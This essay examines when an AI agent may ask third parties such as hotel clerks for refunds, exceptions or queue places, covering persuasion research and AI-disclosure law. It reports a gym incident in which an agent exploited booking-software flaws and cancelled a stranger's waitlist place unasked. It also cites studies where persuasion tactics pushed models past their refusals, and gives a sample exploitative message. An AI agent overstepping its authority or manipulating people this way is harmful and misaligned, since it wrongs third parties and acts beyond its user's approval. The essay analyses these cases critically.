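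The user's approval matters because the clerk is responding to what the user wants, and because the request has a downside for the user. Some people would rather lose $240 than have anyone plead for them, and some would be happy to ask a hotel chain but not a small guesthouse whose owner they like. An agent can usually infer approval from its instructions, much as an assistant can infer authority to hire a courier. When it can't, it should check with the user before making the request.

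"Due" is the hardest word in the list. Someone is due something if a promise, a contract or a fair procedure has given them a claim to it. For example, a patient who has waited their turn is due an appointment. Future hotel guests have no such claim to today's prices, so they would not lose anything they were due if refunds for hospital emergencies added $1.20 to each booking at the invented hotel.

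Entitlements, such as the refund for a cancelled flight, don't have to meet these conditions, however many people claim them.

### What if everyone did that?

Asking whether a third party could treat everyone alike is a version of an old moral test that philosophers call universalization. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) examines whether ordinary people use this test, focusing on actions that are harmless when a few people do them but harmful when many do.

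In one experiment, participants read about twenty people on holiday who fish in the same lake. A new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. One of the twenty, John, wants to use the hook. Some participants read that none of the other nineteen was interested. Others read that all nineteen wanted to use it but had decided against it to protect the fish. In both versions, only John was going to use the hook, so the fish were safe.

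About 600 people who had passed comprehension checks answered. Of these, 76% thought John could use the hook when nobody else was interested, but only 44% did when everyone was. John's action would have had the same effect in both versions, so many participants were apparently thinking about what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same.

Participants might instead have guessed that the community disapproved of the hook. Levine and colleagues tested this by having all the other holidaymakers stick to traditional fishing and varying only whether heavy use of the hook could harm the fish. When heavy use was harmless, 93% of participants found John's action acceptable, compared with 51% when it could harm the fish.

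In a further experiment, John ran a tour boat and could make more money by using a new motor oil. If everyone used the oil it would kill the fish, but John's business wouldn't suffer. Approval still fell, from 71% when nobody else wanted the oil to 42% when everyone did. Participants seemed to care about everyone who used the lake, not just about whether John would harm himself. The hotel guest is in a similar position to John, because a guest who has already got a refund loses little if the hotel then stops giving refunds.

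Levine and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. Let U(0) be how well things go for everyone if nobody does the action, and U(n) how well they go if all n people who would like to do it go ahead. The probability that someone judges the action acceptable is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

Here τ measures how much the difference in outcomes affects the judgment, and β measures a general tendency to disapprove. The number n counts only the people who want to do the action. If it would be disastrous for all of them to do it, U(n) is far below U(0) and P is close to zero. Becoming a dentist passes the test because few people want to do it, even though it would be disastrous if everyone did.

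Not everyone reasons this way. In another experiment, 350 people judged John's action six times, with a different number of interested people each time. 55% always approved, 18% always disapproved, and the other 27% changed their answers, mostly when the fish would start to suffer. Even children aged four to eleven showed some sign of universalizing, but about four in five gave the same answer to both stories they heard.

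These experiments are good evidence that many people recognise the argument, and weaker evidence that it usually decides what they think. They also concern someone who acts without asking permission, whereas an agent asks a clerk, whose ability to refuse gives the hotel some protection.

I would expect the test to matter more for agents than it does for John, whatever most people think about fishing hooks.

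 John decides only for himself, but for a developer whose model acts for every user, "what if everyone did that?" is a forecast.

Whether it is legitimate to ask for an exception depends on how the agent describes the reason. Suppose an agent asks a hotel to refund a non-refundable booking. Every guest who cancels wants the money back, so refunding everyone for that reason would effectively abolish the non-refundable rate. Far fewer guests cancel because a close relative is in hospital, and the hotel could probably afford to refund them all.

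An agent could cheat by making the description very narrow. Few other guests will have a father who went into hospital with a kidney infection on a Tuesday, so refunding all of them would cost almost nothing. Levine and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask why the rule for John shouldn't be that everybody named John may use the hook. The sensible answer is to count only details that matter to the rule or to the case for generosity, which excludes the day of the week and the type of infection.

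### Four requests

The hotel waiver passes fairly easily. The guest is asking the hotel to be generous with its own money, the hotel could treat similar guests alike, and the clerk can refuse. But the most persuasive details are often the most private. The father's diagnosis might move a clerk, but the user may not want a stranger to hear it, and the father hasn't agreed to share it. The agent should then say only that "a parent is in hospital", even if this lowers the chance of a refund.

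Asking for an earlier hospital appointment is harder to justify because someone else may be waiting for it. If the user's symptoms have become worse, the agent should tell the hospital at once. Hospitals generally try to see urgent patients first, so the hospital needs this information to apply its own rule, and the agent is barely asking for an exception. If the receptionist doesn't have the authority to judge symptoms, the agent should ask for a nurse or doctor who does.

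If the user is only anxious, most of the other patients could say the same, and moving the user up would push back someone who has waited longer. The agent could still ask whether the hospital keeps a list for cancelled appointments. Being too timid on behalf of an urgent patient also does harm, as Paliskara and colleagues found in their simulated clinic. A routine patient is entitled to care within a reasonable time, but probably not to a particular Tuesday morning when someone in danger needs it.

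Whether it is legitimate to ask an official for an extension depends largely on what the deadline is for. Suppose the user's parent falls ill in the week a tax form is due. Two more weeks would cause the tax office little trouble, and it could give the same extension to everyone in that position. If the deadline is for a competitive grant, the other applicants gave up evenings and weekends to meet it, and they were entitled to a contest in which everyone had the same amount of time. The official might still grant the extension, but would do better to extend the deadline for everyone.

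Officials also have to think about people who don't ask. If the tax office gives extra time to users whose agents request it, an equally deserving person without an agent pays the penalty. This is a reason for the office to publish the exception, but it gives users little reason not to ask, since the office may never learn that its rule causes trouble unless someone does.

A request to move up the waitlist for a gym class is the weakest of the four. Everyone on the list wants to get in, so wanting it badly doesn't set the user apart, and each person ahead has a claim to their place. Some queue-jumping is accepted, and Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) studied when people find it acceptable. Most people would let a customer who has already ordered food go back to the front for forgotten cutlery, one of the study's examples, which Big Think describes in *Thinking fast and slow about ethics*.

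Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) suggest in *When rules are over-ruled* that we sometimes judge such cases by imagining what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain. The people in the queue would probably agree to let anyone fetch a fork, because it takes seconds and each of them might forget one someday. Three people waiting for a gym class would have no similar reason to let a fourth go first. The agent could reasonably ask the gym whether it has room for one more person or plans a second class, since neither would take a place from anyone.

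### The gym in Melbourne

*Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (Gupta, 2026) reports that a Melbourne man's AI assistant hacked his gym's booking system to get him a place in a class. The man, Andrew Bird, works in the AI industry and described the episode in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*. Popular classes filled quickly and he was tired of refreshing the page, so he gave the job of booking to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6.

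The agent found that weaknesses in the booking software let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, Bird then asked it to move him up a waitlist. It found that the software let one member cancel another's place, and it tried this on the person at the top of the list. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes its message telling Bird that he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to undo the cancellation, it replied that it couldn't add the person back.

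Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, points out that Bird had never asked the agent to remove anyone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, which dates the event to 30 April 2026, describes the removal as part of a test of what the agent could do. Bird's article says the agent could cancel other people's reservations, but not that it did so. The detail that it did comes from a later report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, which Engadget relied on.

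The agent never asked, so nobody had a chance to refuse. The software carried out the cancellation, but that doesn't mean the gym agreed to it. A stranger lost a place they were due, and Bird gained only third place on a waitlist.

Asking is also safer when the agent has misjudged the situation. If it had wrongly asked the gym to move Bird up, staff could have refused and the list would have stayed the same. Bird's instruction had several harmless interpretations, such as watching for cancellations or asking about extra places. Engadget's writer wondered whether users now have to add that they don't want anyone hacked or thrown off a list. They shouldn't have to, so the user's approval has to cover the agent's methods as well as the result.

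Online forms can make it hard to tell asking from taking. Suppose a hotel's website automatically refunds anyone who ticks a box marked "medical emergency". If the user's parent really is ill, an agent that ticks the box is accepting the hotel's offer. But if the user just changed his mind, the agent is taking the money by making a false claim that nobody at the hotel has a chance to refuse.

### Should a loyal agent just ask?

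An obvious objection to all these conditions is that the agent works for the user. If the user may lawfully ask for something, a loyal agent should ask for it and let the third party decide. The clerk knows far more than the agent about the hotel's finances and usual practice. An agent that holds back because it thinks the reason is too weak has refused, on the hotel's behalf, a request the clerk might have granted. It also leaves its user worse off than people whose agents have fewer scruples.

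*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, offers some support for this. It argues that US law should impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and run agents, particularly in high-stakes areas such as healthcare and finance. These companies would have to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task, without hidden conflicts of interest. One of the brief's examples is a travel agent program that books an expensive hotel affiliated with its developer and doesn't mention cheaper, better-reviewed ones.

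This worry strengthens the objection. A company that earns commission from hotels would have a financial reason to build an agent that rarely asks them for refunds. It could describe this as consideration for clerks, and the user might never find out.

But the brief is about conflicts between users and companies, and it doesn't claim that loyalty requires an agent to make every lawful request. Human loyalty doesn't require that either. A good assistant might push hard for her boss's refund and still refuse to ask a hospital to treat him before a sicker patient. The boss would be wrong to ask for that himself, so he has no right to have her ask for him.

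The better reply is that "let the clerk decide" is good advice when the clerk knows what is at stake and any harm falls on the hotel, but much worse advice when the harm falls on someone outside the conversation. A receptionist who hears a moving story about one patient may not have the next patient's notes open, and the next patient can't speak up. Sometimes the third party doesn't know whose request it is. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that an agent using its user's login details looks just like the user, so a business can't tell when the agent is going beyond what the user authorised.

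The objection does show that some conditions should be stricter than others. An agent should be firm about not taking what is owed to someone else, leaving the person it asks free to refuse, and staying within what its user would approve. It can be more relaxed about whether the reason is good enough, because a clerk can judge that too and may well be kinder than the agent expects. In the hotel case, a doubtful reason is usually worth one request if the agent describes it honestly.

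An agent that decides not to ask should tell the user and explain why. That makes it harder for a company to pass off its own interests as good manners, and it lets the user disagree. If Bird's agent had declined to ask for a higher place on the waitlist and told him so, he could still have rung the gym himself.

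## When does a request exploit the person who receives it?

Even when a guest has a good reason to ask for her $240 back, her agent can mistreat the clerk in getting it. Suppose the agent works out that the clerk is in her first week and afraid of complaints, and keeps mentioning complaints until the clerk gives in. The agent has mistreated the clerk even if everything it said was true and the clerk agreed to the refund.

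### Taking unfair advantage

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). Using someone's weakness isn't always unfair. A chess player may attack a gap in his opponent's defence, and a café may sell a sandwich to someone who buys it only because she left her lunch at home.

A deal can exploit someone who agrees to it and even gains from it. One encyclopedia gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if the seller had never come along, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer discussed many such cases in *Exploitation* (1996), and most philosophers now accept that consent doesn't rule out exploitation.

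It is harder to say what makes the price unfair. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the total gain, so the unfairness can't simply be that the seller gains more. Wertheimer proposed that a fair price is one that neither party gets by using a special weakness in the other's situation or judgement, and he took the price in an imaginary competitive market as his standard. A waiver has no market price, but we can similarly ask whether the clerk would have agreed if she had found it easy to refuse. Clerks often find it hard, because they usually can't hang up, have to stay polite, and may get in trouble if someone complains.

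People who defend high prices in emergencies often rely on what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. It holds that a deal can't be morally worse than no deal if the seller was free to walk away, both sides consent and gain, and nobody else loses. An agent that wears a clerk down can't use this defence, because the clerk gains nothing from the waiver and the hotel loses $240.

The encyclopedia also describes a proposal by the philosopher Benjamin Ferguson that one party exploits another only if it gains unfairly and believes, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs the other. Whether software believes anything is disputed, but the "ought to have believed" condition applies easily to the company that built the agent and to a user who reads the transcript.

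People can also exploit kindness. Ferguson has pointed out that if people must be lenient with anyone in trouble, others can take risks and leave those lenient people to cover the losses. A guest who always books the cheap non-refundable rate, planning to have an agent plead for her whenever she changes her mind, takes unfair advantage of the hotel even if the agent is charming on every call.

Manipulation is a separate wrong from exploitation. Philosophers disagree about its definition, but on a common view it means influencing someone by making them think or feel something that the facts don't support, such as panic about a deadline that doesn't exist. The seller in the desert exploits the hiker but doesn't manipulate her, because she understands her situation. Tricking a stubborn friend into seeing a doctor is manipulation, though it doesn't exploit him. Ordinary persuasion gives the hearer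 true and relevant reasons and lets her weigh them, and it can be vivid, well organised and very effective without being manipulative.

### Why people say yes when they would rather say no

Psychologists have found that people who ask for something tend to overestimate how easy it is for the other person to say no. This weakens the defence most people would give for a pushy request, which is that the other person can always refuse.

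Frank Flynn and Vanessa Lake ran six studies for *If you need help, just ask* (2008). In the early studies, people guessed how many strangers they would have to ask for a favour, then went round a campus asking strangers to lend a phone, fill in a questionnaire or walk them towards the gym. They overestimated the number by about 50%, according to Rigoglioso (2008), a Stanford business school article. Charity fundraisers made a similar mistake, and also expected the average donation to be $17 smaller than it was. Flynn and Lake concluded that askers mostly overlooked the discomfort of refusing, which people in the helper's position felt keenly. *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*, a later review by Lake under the name Vanessa Bohns, covers requests to more than 14,000 strangers and reports that askers underestimated compliance by 48% on average.

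Those were requests for harmless help that many of the strangers may have been happy to give. *Underestimating Our Influence over Others' Unethical Behavior and Decisions* (Bohns, Roghaniziad and Xu, 2013) reports experiments with requests that a person ought to refuse. In one, students asked others on campus to sign a form stating, falsely, that they had heard about a new course. The askers expected to approach 8.47 people on average to get three signatures, but needed only 4.39. In another, students asked strangers to write "pickle" in pen in what looked like a library book, supposedly as a prank. They expected to approach 10.73 people to get three to agree, but needed only 4.70, so nearly two in three agreed. Some strangers objected that this was vandalism or asked to use a pencil.

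A follow-up with imaginary scenarios helps explain this. Participants who pictured being urged to read a colleague's private messages, or to buy beer for teenagers, said they would feel less comfortable doing the right thing than participants who pictured no urging. Those who pictured urging someone else did not expect it to make much difference.

The order of requests also matters. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published an experiment in which they phoned women in California and asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the women's cupboards to list the products there. Of those who had answered the soap questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who got only the larger request. Doing a small favour for a stranger seems to make it harder to refuse him a larger one.

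Starting with a large request can also make people more likely to agree to a smaller one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students in Arizona to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 17% agreed. When they first asked for two years of regular volunteering at a detention centre, everyone refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. Cialdini proposed that people treat the smaller request as a concession and feel they owe one in return. Many findings of this kind have failed to replicate, but SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time* reports that a team in Cologne put the same questions to 410 people, compared with Cialdini's 72, and found almost the same pattern. *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) reports that hearing a similar small request first did not produce the effect, which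 supports Cialdini's explanation.

These techniques may be weaker in business. Reingen and Kernan (1979) tried both orders with a commercial request for information, and neither changed compliance significantly compared with a control group.

All the askers in these experiments were human, and the people they asked were mostly students or members of the public with no rule to apply. A hotel clerk refuses requests as part of her job and can cite a policy. She may also find it easier to refuse a machine than a person, though the machine is asking on behalf of a named guest, whom she may not want to disappoint. We can't tell from these studies which effect would be stronger.

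People are much more likely to agree to a request made in person than to one sent by email. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had students each ask ten strangers to complete a questionnaire. On average, 7.15 of the ten agreed face to face, but only 0.21 agreed by email, although the senders had expected more than five. In a second experiment, recipients trusted people who emailed them less than people who asked in person. A bicycle restorer can therefore easily ignore an agent's email, and such emails are a problem mostly because of how many there are. A phone call probably falls in between, since the clerk has to answer a live voice but can't see a face.

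Agents should treat a yes as weaker evidence of willingness than askers tend to think it is, and weaker still if the request was awkward to refuse.

### How persuasive are language models?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a smaller effect. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

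*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants took a quiz while chatting with a partner who tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. The model succeeded more often in both directions, and the people it steered towards wrong answers earned less as a result.

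Quiz answers are closer to a clerk's decision than political opinions are, because participants acted on the advice and bore the consequences. Still, a quiz taker wants the right answer and has reason to listen, while a clerk knows that the caller wants money from her employer, so the quiz results don't show that an agent can talk any clerk into anything. The worry about accuracy still applies. A company that rewarded an agent for every refund it won might end up with one that makes claims about hotel policy, consumer law and sick parents without checking them adequately.

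### The tactics open to an agent

Sympathy is often a good reason to grant a favour. When a hotel is free to refund a guest whose father is ill, the clerk needs to know about the illness, and leaving it out to spare her feelings would be silly. The appeal becomes unfair when the agent treats the clerk as responsible for the suffering, or brings it up again after she has understood. One rough test is whether a detail would still seem relevant to the clerk the next morning, when she explains the refund to her manager. The fact that the guest's father went into hospital on Thursday would, but the fact that the guest cried when she saw the charge probably wouldn't, even if it were true.

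Flattery works differently, since it gives the clerk no reason to waive anything. Thanking her for looking into the matter is ordinary politeness, but if an agent tells her she is clearly the one kind person at the hotel, she can keep that reputation only by agreeing. An agent can pass on a guest's gratitude, but when it calls the clerk wonderful on its own initiative, the praise is emptier than a guest's because it expresses nobody's feelings.

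It is easy to check whether a deadline is real. If the hotel sends its charges to the bank at midnight, an agent asking for a refund should mention this to the clerk, because a refund is simpler before then. An invented deadline is a lie. It also stops the clerk from asking someone senior, and the agent may have invented it for that reason.

The fairness of a **threat** depends on whether the hotel owes the money. Suppose its published policy promises refunds for family emergencies and it won't pay. The guest may fairly warn it that she will dispute the charge with her card company, because her complaint would be true. If she only hopes for an exception, she agreed to the charge and has no honest ground for a dispute. The threat would work because fighting a dispute takes staff time and usually a fee, so the hotel might prefer to give up the $240.

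Reviews are slightly trickier, because a guest is entitled to write that the hotel kept her money when her father was ill, and other travellers may want to know. But offering to keep quiet in return for $240 deprives those travellers of the review. If she means to write one, she can do so after the hotel has decided. The agent doesn't need to mention a review to the hotel, and it certainly shouldn't name the clerk.

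Trying several clerks until one gives way takes almost no effort for an agent. Suppose each clerk at a strict hotel would grant this waiver 30% of the time, independently of the others. An agent that phones once has a 30% chance, and one that reaches five different clerks has an 83% chance. The guest's reason hasn't improved, and the hotel's policy has in effect become that of its softest employee. None of the five sees the whole pattern, so none of them can object to it. Calling back is fine if the first person had no authority, or if the agent has something new to add. An agent that wants another opinion can tell the second clerk about the first one's answer, or ask for whoever reviews such decisions. (How many times it may try is a question about repeated contact.)

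An agent exploits people most clearly when it chooses a junior clerk or a volunteer because they are easy to pressure, but talking to a junior clerk who happens to answer is not exploitation. The agent should look for someone with the authority to grant the request, and that person is often harder to pressure. A volunteer also has no set finishing time and no employer to absorb the burden.

This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains its agent on which calls succeed, and waivers are most common at three in the morning, when a trainee is alone at the desk. The agent might start calling at three without any instruction about trainees. Ferguson's phrase "ought to have believed" is useful here, because the company could have checked when its agent was calling.

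An agent can also exploit people through the order of its requests, though ordinary bargaining looks much the same. An agent that asks for a full refund and then accepts a credit has done nothing wrong if the user really wanted the refund. But if it first demands $240 plus two free nights only to make $240 sound like a concession, it is deliberately using Cialdini's effect. The clerk feels she owes something in return when the agent drops a demand that nobody meant.

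### One message, three ways

The following messages all make the same request. Italics mark the sentences that change its character.

A plain version might read:

> I'm an AI agent writing for Ruth Keller, who cancelled booking 4417 on Thursday because her father had gone into hospital. She booked a non-refundable rate, so I know the hotel can keep the $240. Would you be willing to refund some or all of it? If you can't decide this yourself, could you tell me who can? She'll understand if the answer is no.

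A pressing version:

> I'm an AI agent writing for Ruth Keller, who cancelled booking 4417 on Thursday because her father had gone into hospital. It has been a very hard week for her, and $240 is a lot of money. *Most hotels refund guests in this situation without a second thought.* Would you be willing to do the same? *Please confirm by five o'clock today so that she has one less thing to worry about.*

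And an exploitative one:

> I'm an AI agent writing for Ruth Keller, who cancelled booking 4417 on Thursday because her father had gone into hospital. *I can see that you're new, and that you care about guests more than the people who write the rules.* *You don't need to bother your manager with this.* *She is with her father now, and I'd hate to have to tell them both that you said no.* *She is writing her review tonight and would love to mention you by name for the right reasons.*

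The second message opens with true and relevant facts, and "a very hard week" is fair if Ruth said so. The claim about other hotels is doubtful, and the agent almost certainly hasn't checked it. If the agent had checked and could name three nearby hotels that do this, the claim would be ordinary persuasion. The agent also set the five o'clock deadline itself. A confident clerk would ignore both the claim and the deadline and decide for herself, so the message is pushy and a little manipulative, but probably not exploitative.

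In the third message, every marked sentence is about the clerk, and none gives the hotel a reason to refund the money. The agent has singled out her inexperience, steered her away from the person who could help her refuse, made her responsible for a sick man's feelings, and hinted at what a review might do to her. Each sentence could be true, and Ruth may well be writing a review tonight, so an agent that checked its messages only for false statements would send this one.

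The plain message makes refusing easy, so it will sometimes fail where the third message would have worked. Some users will feel they are getting too little for their subscription. But a clerk who pays up to protect her own reputation isn't really granting the request.

### When the front desk is also an AI

Many hotels now answer guests with software, so the agent may be asking another agent. The experiments on awkward refusals don't apply in that case, but language models have other weaknesses.

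Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested models in the role of a senior associate at an audit firm, checking a manufacturer's accounts. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for debts it might never collect, but the audit team expected about $1.9 to $2 million. After the model gave its own estimate, Wang told it that someone considered the estimate too high or too low, without offering new information. Wang sent 9,050 follow-ups, including neutral controls, across twelve set-ups of GPT-6, Claude, Gemma and Qwen models, and varied who objected.

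The models usually resisted pressure from the person with something to gain. When the company's finance chief called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it. Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered it about a third of the time and the Qwen models about a quarter. An equally unsupported objection from the audit partner changed the average estimate significantly in nine of the twelve set-ups, and one from a colleague of equal rank did so in seven. A reviewer from a different firm had about as much influence as the colleague. Whether the objector had a stake in the answer seemed to affect the estimates more than whether the objector belonged to the firm.

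Hints of a job from the client or a promotion from the partner backfired. Across all the set-ups and both kinds of hint, the models were 41 percentage points more likely to refer the case to a superior than after an irrelevant remark of similar length. When the finance chief added that his company was hiring and liked the auditor's work, most of the commercial models referred the case, and one Opus response called it "a self-interest threat to my independence".

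A guest asking for a refund resembles the finance chief, since she plainly wants the money. A good front-desk model may therefore hold firm if her agent merely insists, and may refer the agent to a manager if it offers a glowing review. The danger is an agent that poses as someone without a stake. Wang's results suggest that some models would give way if the agent lied about its identity and claimed to be calling from the hotel's head office, though the GPT-6 models and Opus mostly moved only towards the more cautious figure.

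These results come from an invented audit in which each objection was made once, without an argument, whereas a refund call includes a story and usually several attempts. Wang also cites less reassuring work on models in other jobs. Nakash and colleagues studied self-interested customers who talked a customer-service agent into exceptions that its policy forbade, and Balakavi found that a model sorting sales leads nearly always believed a salesman with a stake in the outcome over the written records. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, used classic persuasion techniques on GPT-4o mini, a small model now well out of date. Across 28,000 conversations, the techniques raised its compliance from 33% to 72% on requests it was supposed to refuse.

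An agent might find a front-desk model that refuses a refund twice and grants it the third time, whatever reason the agent gives. Leaving aside whether the software itself has interests, pressing it does not have most of what was wrong with the exploitative message, because no clerk dreads a complaint or goes home upset.

There is a case for letting the hotel bear the loss. It chose software to save on wages, and it could have tested the software, capped its refunds or kept a person on the desk. Courts have been reluctant to let companies deny responsibility for their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The hotel's case is different, though, because the Air Canada passenger asked an honest question and believed the answer.

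The hotel authorised its software to consider guests' reasons, but the agent that asks a third time because third requests succeed offers no new reason. A human customer who knows that a clerk is exceeding her authority can't fairly hold the hotel to what the clerk agrees to, and under agency law usually can't do so legally either. As with the Melbourne gym's booking system, the software's response shows only what the software will do, and the agent has good reason to think the owner would object.

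Pressing an easily persuaded AI model for favours can wrong the firm behind it, and this is closer to taking something from the firm than to bullying. An agent may still make an honest request of a hotel's front-desk model and accept a generous answer without investigating whether the hotel meant to be so generous. If the answer is absurd, such as a refund plus three free nights that nobody asked for, the agent should ask a member of staff to confirm the offer before the user relies on it.

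This is more urgent with agents than with one cunning guest, because a weakness in a popular front-desk model exists at every hotel that uses it, and a popular agent that has learned the weakness can use it for every guest. Wang suggests instructing models to treat an objection without evidence as a request for evidence, but doesn't claim to know that this works. A hotel could apply the same idea to refunds by giving the same reply when a guest asks again with nothing new. Guests whose circumstances had changed would still have new information to give.

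## What must the agent tell the person it asks?

Suppose an agent calls a hotel to ask for a refund for Ruth Keller, whose father has gone into hospital. Even if the agent avoids flattery and threats, it may not know what to say. The clerk may ask whether she is talking to a real person, and may hang up if the answer is no. She may also ask what is wrong with Ruth's father, which Ruth might not want a stranger to know. The agent is supposed to be honest with the clerk, protect Ruth's privacy and get her money back, and sometimes it can't do all three.

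### Does it have to say that it is an AI?

People argued about this in 2018, when Google played recordings of its Duplex system phoning a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the staff gave no sign of knowing they were talking to software. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself, though hardly any law required this.

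California passed a law on bots later that year, but it covers very little of what agents now do. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity. It applies only if the person behind the bot also means to deceive someone about the content of the message, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A phone call to a hotel isn't online in the ordinary sense, and asking for a refund hardly encourages a sale. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the law, but it stalled in committee.

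According to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), California's governor has signed a bill that requires businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot and to let them ask for a human. A hotel chain of that size must therefore tell guests when they are talking to its chatbot, but its clerk has no matching right when a guest's agent calls.

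US federal law deals mainly with consent. The FCC (2024), which regulates American phone calls, confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against nuisance calls. Callers who use an artificial voice need prior consent to ring certain kinds of line. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from September, includes home lines and mobile phones, and eCFR's *Delivery restrictions* adds the emergency lines of hospitals and doctors' offices. A hotel's ordinary business line generally falls outside these categories, but the owner of a small guesthouse may well answer on a mobile. These consent rules probably explain why Cursor's terms let Grok Bot customers phone only people who have agreed to hear from them.

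An artificial-voice message must also identify whoever is responsible for the call, as JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains. The clerk then knows whose call it is, but not necessarily that she is talking to software. The FCC has proposed requiring callers to disclose this during the call. EPIC, a privacy group, supports the proposal, but it isn't binding.

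The European Union goes much further. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, companies must design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a July 2026 amendment postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one. The duty has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

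The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that agents that make bookings or negotiate must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. On the phone, they should disclose this in words at the start of the call, since a special tone isn't enough, and they must also tell anyone who asks. A vague reference to an "assistant" doesn't count, so Grok Bot's notice that a "virtual assistant" is calling might need rewording.

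Under the guidelines, the exception for obvious cases covers only situations where almost no doubt remains, so a company can't assume that clerks will recognise a synthetic voice. The duty falls on the company that provides the agent, not on a private user like Ruth. If Ruth reads an email that her agent has drafted and sends it herself, Article 50 doesn't require her to mention the agent.

The guidelines are not binding, and a court might question their requirement to name the user, because Article 50 itself mentions only telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Still, if Ruth had booked a room in Lisbon, her agent would have had to introduce itself as an AI. If the hotel were in Ohio, federal law would probably let the agent give her name without saying whether it was an AI.

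### What if honest agents get hung up on?

Some evidence suggests that agents do worse when they say they are AI. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received a sales call from either a chatbot or a person. When the chatbot didn't say what it was, it sold as much as the company's proficient staff. When it said so at the start, purchases fell by about 80% and the calls were much shorter. Saying so later in the call did less harm, and customers who had used AI before minded less.

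The effect on refund calls is probably smaller. Someone who gets an unexpected sales call loses nothing by hanging up, while a hotel pays its clerks to talk to guests, and this guest has a booking number. Many clerks have also used AI themselves. But nobody seems to have run the same experiment on clerks, and even a small effect would matter to a deaf guest who can't easily make the call herself.

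If disclosing that it is an AI halved an agent's chance of getting a refund, the lost refunds would be ones that clerks would have given only because they thought a person was calling. Clerks might assume that a person had gone to some trouble, or find a person harder to refuse.

An agent should say what it is before it asks for anything. Saying "I'm an AI agent calling for Ruth Keller about booking 4417" takes about five seconds. If the user is deaf and happy for the agent to say so, it can add that, which gives the hotel clerk a reason to stay on the line. Hotels could help by offering a form or an email address to agents that identify themselves, instead of hanging up on them.

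### Do its reasons have to be true?

Lawyers are a good model for an agent because they have long had to be both loyal and honest. Like an agent, a lawyer represents someone who wants a particular outcome and deals with people who can't see that person's records. Under Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, a lawyer acting for a client may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to anyone else. The lawyer can still argue one side of the case, and generally doesn't have to volunteer facts that would hurt the client.

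The rule clearly forbids false claims. If Ruth's father is at home, her agent can't say that he is in hospital. It also can't say that the hotel's website promises refunds when it doesn't, even if Ruth would be happy with the result.

A true reason can deceive just as well. Suppose Ruth's father went into hospital on Thursday, but she had decided on Tuesday to skip the trip because rain was forecast. "Ruth cancelled on Thursday, and her father is in hospital" is accurate, but any clerk who hears it will think she cancelled because of him. The official comment on Rule 4.1 treats partly true but misleading statements as a form of misrepresentation. An agent can test a reason by considering whether the clerk would feel cheated if she learned the rest, and here she would.

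The agent can usually leave facts out. It doesn't have to mention that Ruth could easily afford to lose $240, as long as it doesn't say or hint that money is tight. But if Ruth's travel insurer has already paid her for the room, keeping quiet about that would help her collect twice. Rule 4.1 requires lawyers to speak up when silence would assist a client's fraud, unless their duty of confidentiality forbids it, in which case they can usually avoid taking part by withdrawing. An agent can likewise drop the request and tell its user why.

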